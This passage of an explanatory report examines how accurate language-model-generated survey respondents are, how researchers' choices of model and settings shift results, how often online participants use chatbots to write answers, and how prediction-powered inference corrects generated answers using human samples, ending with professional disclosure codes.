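The human sample size in the table is approximate and calculated from the two figures above it. A researcher who trusted the generated ratings and recruited 33 people would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the real change. If the study missed it, the researcher might conclude that partisan hostility had not grown.

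Bisbee and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one trait when the other traits stay the same. They ran 22 regressions on the human ratings and the same 22 on the generated ones. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the two sources, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. About 15% of all the coefficients would therefore have misled a researcher about the direction of a relationship, for example by suggesting that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel cooler. Coefficients for ideology matched best, and those for most non-political traits matched much less well. With thousands of participants, even a modest difference can be statistically significant, so not all of the 48% are serious errors.

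The results also depended on the prompt and the date. Leaving party and ideology out of the persona greatly increased the errors for politically charged groups. The team ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to the April ones. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. A researcher comparing April with July might have mistaken this change in the software for a decline in Americans' hostility to each other.

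These percentages describe a model from 2023 and may not hold for current ones, but newer models have made the same kinds of error. GPT-4o's intervals for presidential approval were as overconfident as GPT-3.5's for the thermometers. In Ma and colleagues' study of musical taste, models including GPT-4.1 reversed the racial difference in liking for pop.

### One data set, many possible conclusions

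When researchers generate survey answers, several choices of model, prompt or temperature are often equally defensible but lead to different results. Statisticians call this analytic flexibility. It has long been a problem in research with human participants, where trying many analyses and reporting only one can make a chance result look like a discovery.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins measured the effect of this flexibility against the answers of 85 people to questions about whether people generally get what they deserve and about their gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. In this group, belief in a just world and racial preference had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, using nine models and varying the temperature or level of reasoning, the amount of demographic detail and the way the questions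 were presented.

The synthetic correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With 85 participants, both extremes would be statistically significant, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship or a clear negative one. The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with detailed personas and one question per prompt. Changing only the temperature gave these results:

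| Temperature | Synthetic correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

Part of the error arises because the benchmark has only 85 people. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The synthetic samples were typically off by 0.26, which is hardly worse. But the range of −0.40 to 0.78 also appeared among the 31 usable versions with a temperature of zero, where the draws hardly vary, so random sampling of tokens cannot explain most of that range.

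Choosing the version that best matched known human answers did not solve the problem here. Cummins picked the best version using half of the participants, where its correlation was 0.169 and the human one was 0.165. On the other half, the same version gave a correlation of −0.02, while the human one was 0.36. Versions that were better at ranking people by their belief in a just world also tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation, so a version that scores well on one measure may not score well on another.

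Cummins also repeated Argyle and colleagues' third study, which had tested whether generated answers reproduce the links between political traits and opinions. Using 500 ANES participants and 66 versions, Cummins compared the strengths of these links in the human and synthetic data. In the 53 versions with enough usable answers, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 data. This time, the version chosen on half the participants also performed well on the other half, with the correlation falling only from 0.88 to 0.80, perhaps because the sample was larger. This version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, a setting that had performed poorly in the first study.

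Giving the model more information about each person can also make its estimates less accurate. For its second report, Verasight took its most accurate earlier method and added step-by-step reasoning and each participant's real voting record. One version also included the person's opinion of President Trump's tariffs. All three new versions estimated Trump's approval less accurately than the original, and the version with the most information was the least accurate.

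A different version was most accurate on each of the three questions in that report. One came within a point of the human result on voting intention for Congress but was the least accurate on Trump's approval. A pollster who tuned a model to match the last election might therefore make it worse at measuring opinion of the president. Verasight found that opinions on tariffs helped the model match individuals but did not correct the totals, possibly because the model assigned too many undecided people to one side.

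Researchers' freedom to try different versions of a study is harder to control in silicon sampling than in ordinary surveys. A researcher who dislikes the result of a human survey has to pay for a new one, whereas a new synthetic sample may cost a few dollars. Readers cannot tell how many versions a researcher tried unless the researcher reports them. Cummins recommends that researchers state the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating any answers, and then show how the result varies across reasonable choices.

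### Why the errors go unnoticed

Generated text is usually fluent, which can make false information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 participants each asked a chatbot a health question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small warning icon did not reduce their trust, but those who clicked a button to check the information became more sceptical.

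The experiment studied people asking about health, so it is only indirect evidence about researchers reading survey data. Researchers know more about their subject and may be harder to mislead. But they usually cannot check a synthetic respondent's invented reason for an opinion the way someone can look up a false medical claim.

In the study by Bisbee and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation and a confidence rating with every thermometer score. A reader who checked a score against its explanation would often find them consistent, because the same model produced both. The check would not reveal that the score was 15 points too low for people of that kind.

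Clean data can also be misleading. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 11,114 people who had signed up to take online surveys. When asked what politicians should know about their situation, 19% gave no real answer and another 12% wrote something irrelevant, meaningless or probably generated. A synthetic sample would have relevant, complete answers from nearly everyone, so a researcher might prefer it, even though most of the answers in the Pew survey came from people describing their own lives.

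### Generated answers in human surveys

Some survey participants use chatbots to write their answers without telling the researchers, who then mistake partly synthetic data for human data. Most earlier estimates of how often this happens relied on participants' own reports or on imperfect detection software.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, looked for AI-assisted submissions on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used the chatbot at least weekly and matched them with the times of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

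ChatGPT had assisted with 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over the three years, yet 68% of the workers had used it in this way at least once. A small group, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots, which the team could not observe, or lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably seek this kind of help more often than other people. The model's judgements matched human ones fairly well in a check of 100 submissions, but when the measured rate is only 1%, even a few false alarms per thousand submissions would noticeably inflate it.

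Other websites have much worse problems. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in summer 2025. They looked for signs of AI use in how participants entered their answers and asked them whether they had used it. They could not be certain who had used a chatbot, so their figures are shares of suspected users.

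| Source | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, observed | 1% | Submissions on Prolific by weekly ChatGPT users |
| Sehgal and colleagues, asked directly | 11% | Prolific workers who had ever used AI for a study |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | 8% | Participants in one survey |
| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | 84% | Participants in the same survey |
| Mercer, online opt-in survey | 1% | Answers to one open question in November 2024 |

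The Prolific figure of 8% is only four people out of 50. Pew's 1% covers answers in an obvious chatbot style, and Mercer notes that the reviewers may have missed subtler ones. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* compared seven survey studies and found significantly more generated answers in those from after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. Generated answers in that survey were more alike than human ones.

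### The effect on results

If generated answers replace a share *c* of the human ones, the overall result moves by

*c · (generated average − human average)*

Even a small share of generated answers can seriously distort the measured share of a rare opinion. If 1% of people hold an opinion, replacing 1% of the human answers with generated answers that all express it nearly doubles the measured share, to about 2%. The same replacement has little effect on a common opinion. If 52% of people support a proposal and all the generated answers support it, measured support rises only to about 52.5%.

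AI-assisted submissions can bias an experiment's measured effect in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a treatment effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of submissions were AI-assisted, the drop expected if those submissions showed no effect. At a rate of 1%, the effect would fall only to about 0.396. Another simulation they cite found an increase of 2.3 percentage points at a rate of 4.4%.

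The effect also depends on which questions people get help with. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 55% of the assisted submissions included generated content for a subjective question, such as one on attitudes or preferences. Workers often used ChatGPT for only part of a study, so an assisted submission may still contain many genuine answers.

In Xu and Malkin's survey, participants suspected of using a language model wrote longer answers, typically 31 words compared with 12, and mentioned four themes rather than one. Only 11% of them wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 30% of other participants. A researcher relying on these detailed answers would underestimate how many people want their data deleted.

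Suspected chatbot users also gave significantly different answers to six of the nine multiple-choice questions about opinions and experience. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. It is not clear that a chatbot produced this difference, because only 67% of them passed a simple reading check that the leading chatbots passed easily, compared with 91% of the other respondents. They may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) also found that suspicious responses affected numerical conclusions differently from conclusions based on written answers.

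Researchers try to detect generated answers from their wording, from records of how participants completed the survey, and from patterns across all of one person's answers. No single method is reliable, especially for short answers, and strict screening can remove honest participants. Mercer tested three ways of removing bogus respondents, most of whom had probably not used AI. Two improved the data somewhat. The third kept only people whose details matched a voter file. It slightly increased the error because most of the people it removed were genuine, including many who had declined to give their name and address.

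Undisclosed generated answers can also distort tests of synthetic respondents, because those tests use human surveys as the benchmark. Suppose that 60% of people agree with a statement and a model reports 80%. If similar models wrote 10% of the answers in the human survey, the survey would show 62%, and the model's error would appear to be 18 points instead of 20. On a platform where most answers were generated, a poor simulation could closely match the supposed human data.

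## How can generated answers be used alongside human ones?

Researchers can survey a few hundred people to measure the error in a model's answers, then correct a much larger set of generated answers for that error. The corrected result has a valid margin of error, which a purely synthetic survey lacks. So far the gains have been small. In tests on real data, adding generated answers improved precision about as much as enlarging the human sample by 1% to 14%. Generated answers may be more useful before a survey, for testing the questionnaire and choosing what to study.

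### Correcting the model's error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. They tried it on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology. In an opinion survey, it has four steps:

1. Collect answers from *n* randomly chosen people.
2. Have the model generate an answer for each of these people from traits such as age and education.
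3. Have it generate answers for *N* other members of the same population, whose traits the researcher has but whose opinions nobody has asked for.
4. Compare the human and generated answers for the *n* people, and use the difference to correct the generated average.

The estimate is

*mean(Y) − λ · [mean(f on n) − mean(f on N)]*

*Y* stands for the human answers and *f* for the generated ones, so the brackets contain the average generated answer for the *n* people minus the average for the *N* others. The number λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the generated answers. When λ is 0, the estimate is the human average. Angelopoulos and colleagues' original formula fixed λ at 1, and a later version let researchers choose it.

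Suppose 52% of 500 people support a proposal. The model's answers show 60% support among the same 500 people and 61% among everyone else. With λ at 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 61), or 53%. This equals 61 minus the 8 points by which the model overstates support among the 500. With λ at 0.3, the estimate is 52.3%.

The model's 8-point error does no harm because it affects both generated averages and cancels out. Over many repeated surveys, the difference in the brackets would average zero, however biased the model was. This requires three assumptions:

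- The *n* people and the *N* others are random samples from the same population, or the researcher has weighted them to match it.
- One person's answer does not affect another's.
- The model has not learned from the answers used to correct it. If researchers had fine-tuned it on the 500 answers, it might simply repeat them. Its error would then appear to be zero, and the 61% would go uncorrected.

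Survey statisticians knew this formula as the difference estimator long before language models existed. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Uncorrected regressions can be misleading even when the predictions are accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Using these labels in a regression without correction produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

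### How much precision do generated answers add?

When *N* is very large, the variance of the estimate is

*Var(Y − λf) / n*

If the generated answers predict some of the differences between people, subtracting *λf* removes part of the variation in *Y*. The best λ is *ρ* (rho), the correlation between human and generated answers across people, times the standard deviation of the human answers, divided by that of the generated ones. With this λ, the variance is 1 − *ρ*² times that of the human sample alone.

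At a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls by 9%, so 500 people are worth 500/0.91, or about 549. In the example above, the best λ is also about 0.3:

| λ | Estimate | Margin of error | Human sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 4.4 points | 500 |
| 0.3 | 52.3% | 4.2 points | 549 |
| 1 | 53.0% | 5.1 points | 364 |

Giving the generated answers full weight (λ = 1) is worse here than ignoring them, because it adds more random variation than it removes. If the human and generated answers vary equally, full weight helps only when their correlation is above 0.5.

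The gain is small when generated answers correlate weakly with human ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the estimate from the 500 people becomes as precise as one from 505 people. The equivalent sample is 667 people at a correlation of 0.5 and 980 at 0.7. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies had an average correlation of 0.197 with their human counterparts, which would make the equivalent sample about 520.

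A model can match the overall survey result and still add nothing to a human sample. If it correctly reports 52% support but assigns the supporters at random, its answers have zero correlation with people's actual answers. A model that overstates support by 20 points can still be useful if it distinguishes likely supporters from likely opponents. Most published accuracy figures for synthetic surveys concern overall shares, so they don't show much about how much a model could add.

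The savings may be modest too. If each human interview costs $5, not having to interview the 49 extra people in the example saves $245. The same 9.8% gain would save far more in a study of 10,000 people, or in one whose participants are expensive to recruit.

### Gains in real studies

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to social science. In a mixed-subjects design, human participants provide the reference data, and researchers treat a model's predictions as "potentially informative observations". Given a budget and the cost of each kind of answer, researchers can also calculate how many people to recruit and how many predictions to generate.

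Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 generated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, a group that includes Broska, the combined data were no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. The 100,000 generated decisions therefore added no more precision than 1,275 additional human ones would have.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) measured the gain on three questions from large American surveys. The first was what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, which was used to estimate their energy intake. The other two, from Pew's panel, were how people's standard of living compared with their parents' and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. For each question, the team used 100 people's answers for the correction and had a language model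 generate answers for the remaining participants.

The table gives averages over the three questions. Error is a percentage of the true average, and the last two columns show the change in effective sample size compared with using the 100 human answers alone.

| How the model generated answers | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected with the best λ | Change in sample size, λ = 1 | Change in sample size, best λ |
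|---|---|---|---|---|
| From demographic traits | 56% | 4% | −32% | +4% |
| From traits and a summary of past answers | 51% | 5% | −36% | +7% |
| After fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the survey | 35% | 3% | −37% | +2% |
| After fine-tuning on other survey data | 86% | 3% | −43% | +1% |

Correction removed most of the error, but much of that improvement came from the 100 human answers, which would have given a reasonable estimate on their own. The gain in precision was largest for the diet question, where using past answers made the estimate from 100 people as precise as one from 114. For the Pew questions, the gain never exceeded 6%. With λ fixed at 1, precision fell in all 12 combinations of question and method.

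Krsteski and colleagues also asked how best to divide a limited number of human answers between fine-tuning, which improves the model, and correction, which measures its error. They found that researchers should reserve most of the answers for correction.

The models in these tests were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and better ones could raise the correlation. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned two open models on about 2.9 million responses from social science experiments. The fine-tuned models' errors on new experiments were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's, but lower average error does not necessarily mean a higher correlation within a single survey question.

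No model can predict people's answers perfectly, because people often answer the same question differently on different days and, as Hullman and colleagues point out, only a minority may hold political views consistent enough for one opinion to predict another. Statistical methods can still improve, however, since some earlier versions of prediction-powered inference made poor use of the available data.

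In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive several corrected estimators of the average treatment effect in experiments. Under stated design conditions, these are unbiased even in small samples. One type adjusts λ separately for each group in the experiment. The guide to their software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describes the possible increase in precision as substantial, but Broska and Krsteski's teams measured much smaller gains.

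### Where correction fails

A researcher cannot measure a model's error on a question without human answers to it. Estimating that error from another question is risky, because Verasight's synthetic surveys were off by about 2 points on some questions and about 30 on others. Each question therefore needs its own human answers, which rules out the cheapest form of silicon sampling, in which only the model answers.

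Correction still gives a valid estimate on a new topic if researchers have surveyed people about it. But if the model knows little about the topic, the correlation between its answers and human ones will probably be near zero, and so will the best λ. The generated answers then add almost nothing to the human survey, and the computation used to produce them is wasted. This is likely to happen with elections. The research firm Verian warns that training data lacks short-term trends and local issues, and that synthetic samples perform poorly in election research.

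An unrepresentative human sample causes a more serious problem, because the correction treats the human answers as correct. Suppose half the population are graduates, but 80% of respondents are. If 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates support a proposal, true support is 50%, but support in the sample is 56%.

A model might exaggerate the difference, predicting 90% support among graduates and 30% among others. Its average is then 78% for the sample and 60% for the population. With λ at 1, the estimate becomes 56 − (78 − 60), or 38%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 56%. Weighting the respondents to match the population before applying the correction would give 50%. But if graduates who respond think differently from graduates who do not, neither weighting by education nor the model can reveal that difference.

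Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible method by Guerdan and colleagues that combines correction with weighting. It remains valid if either the weighting model or the prediction model is right, but both can be wrong.

Generated answers also do little to improve estimates for small groups. If a survey of 500 people includes 20 farmers who are evenly split on a question, the margin of error for farmers is about 22 points. At a correlation of 0.3 between generated and human answers, even a million generated farmers would reduce it only to about 21. Twenty people are also too few to estimate the best λ reliably. Correcting the farmers' generated answers by the model's average error across the whole sample would introduce bias if the model is less accurate for farmers. If it overstates support by 8 points overall but by 20 among farmers, subtracting 8 leaves the estimate for farmers 12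 points too high.

These limits matter because one of the main attractions of synthetic respondents is the prospect of simulating hard-to-reach groups. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) suspect that models are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. They wrote the report as a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters.

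Correction also applies only to the estimate a researcher calculates. As Krsteski and colleagues note, it does not make the individual generated answers valid. A researcher who has corrected the overall level of support still cannot justify quoting a synthetic farmer's reasons, or calculating a new correlation from the same generated data without correcting that too.

### Uses that need less accuracy

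Synthetic respondents can help test a questionnaire even if their opinions are unrealistic, because a researcher can confirm the faults they reveal by reading the questionnaire. Rothschild and colleagues recommend running a draft through a model many times, with different personas, to find ambiguous wording and broken skip patterns. With a broken skip pattern, for instance, people who have never owned a car may still get a question about how often they drive it.

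Simulated respondents cannot reveal every problem with a survey. They do not get tired, so they cannot show at which question people lose patience. They may also understand a technical term that confuses half the public. A pilot with real people is still necessary to find these problems.

There is little direct evidence that simulated pilots improve questionnaires. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' answers matched those of computer security professionals. They concluded that the models were useful for piloting and generating hypotheses but could not replace the experts. However, they did not test whether a simulated pilot led to a better survey, and one of their comparisons involved only six experts.

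The evidence is stronger for choosing which experiments to run. Suppose a campaign has ten possible messages but can test only one on real people. If predicted and actual effects have a correlation *r* and follow a normal distribution, picking the message with the highest predicted effect gives, on average, a fraction *r* of the improvement over a random choice that picking the best message would give. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-4, which would give 85% of that improvement. This may be optimistic, because their figure covers many different experiments, and ten similar messages on one issue are probably harder to rank.

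Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate". Researchers use a simulation to form a hypothesis, then test it on people. If the model is wrong about a promising effect, the human study will probably expose the error, though running it takes some time and money. But an error can go unnoticed when the model wrongly predicts that a message will fail, because the campaign then never tests that message. Including a few randomly chosen messages in the human test would show how often this happens.

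Model predictions are less suitable for deciding how many people to recruit, because generated answers vary too little, which makes the calculated sample size too small. A researcher can avoid this by using a model to rank study designs and an earlier human survey to estimate how much answers vary.

Generated answers can also fill in those that real participants left blank, which is called imputation. Rothschild and colleagues consider this riskier than testing a questionnaire. Researchers can check that the generated answers are plausible, for example that no 65-year-old woman is recorded as having a prescription for birth control. They can also compare the overall share of people giving each answer with other surveys. But people who skip a question may differ from those who answer it, so the model's error on the known answers may not match its error on the missing ones.

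### What professional bodies and pollsters require

In May 2026, Rothschild and colleagues published the AAPOR task force's recommendations, which do not prohibit synthetic respondents but would require researchers who use them to state which tasks AI performed, explain in plain language what it did, and report how people checked its work and how many human respondents took part. At publication, these rules were a proposed change to AAPOR's code, awaiting a vote by its members.

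The task force also says researchers should not call generated data a "poll" or a "survey", or synthetic respondents "participants". Its suggested statement for synthetic studies adds that such data cannot have a margin of error. However, a corrected estimate from a sample that mixes human and generated answers can have one, and the task force mentions prediction-powered inference as a suitable method.

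ESOMAR, an international association of researchers, and the International Chamber of Commerce revised their joint code for market research in 2025. ICC/ESOMAR (2025) requires researchers to tell clients about any use of synthetic data or synthetic personas and to state the extent of human oversight. When they publish findings, researchers must disclose synthetic data that played a "significant role". The code does not define that term, so a company could argue that generated answers played only a minor part. Members of ESOMAR and of other associations that adopt the code must follow it.

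Digital twins also raise a question of consent. The Insights Association, an American trade body, warns in its guidance that participants may not expect researchers to use their data to simulate respondents. It advises researchers to explain such uses in the consent form. If an old form does not cover them, researchers should consider carefully whether they may include the data.

Some pollsters go further than these codes. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, says, "We only interview real people." Pew has tested synthetic respondents but does not use them for its reported results. Kennedy accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but argues that the point of polling is to give the public a voice. Better accuracy alone would therefore not change Pew's position.

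Gallup also keeps simulated responses out of its published estimates, but it is still testing them, so its position depends more on the evidence. Jenny Marlar, who co-wrote Gallup's announcement of this research, also co-chaired the AAPOR task force.

### What a study should disclose

Readers can learn from AAPOR's four required items whether people or software gave the answers, but they need more detail to repeat the study. The task force therefore lists further details and urges academic journals to require them for publication. The list below combines the most important of these details with items that follow from the statistics of correction and from Cummins' work on analytic flexibility.

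- The model's exact name and version, and the dates of use. A researcher working through a company's platform may not have this information and should then say so.
- The prompts, the temperature and other settings, and the number of runs.
- Any fine-tuning or retrieval, with the source of the data, so that readers can judge whether the model had already seen the answers.
- How many versions of the simulation the researchers tried, and how much the result varied between them.
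- How they recruited the human sample and weighted it.
- The result from the human answers alone, next to the corrected one.
- The values of *n*, *N* and λ, and the correlation between human and generated answers, for each question.

The task force advises against reporting the number of AI instances, because it is a poor guide to the quality of the data. But its own model statement begins with a count of 500 synthetic responses. In a corrected study, *N* is part of the formula and readers need it, but researchers should never add it to the number of people and present the total as the sample size.

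Two sentences could report the main result of this section's example: "Of 500 randomly selected adults, 52% supported the proposal, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Adding answers that a language model generated for 50,000 other adults, with λ at 0.3, gives an estimate of 52.3% and a margin of 4.2 points." Readers can then see that nearly all the evidence comes from the 500 people.
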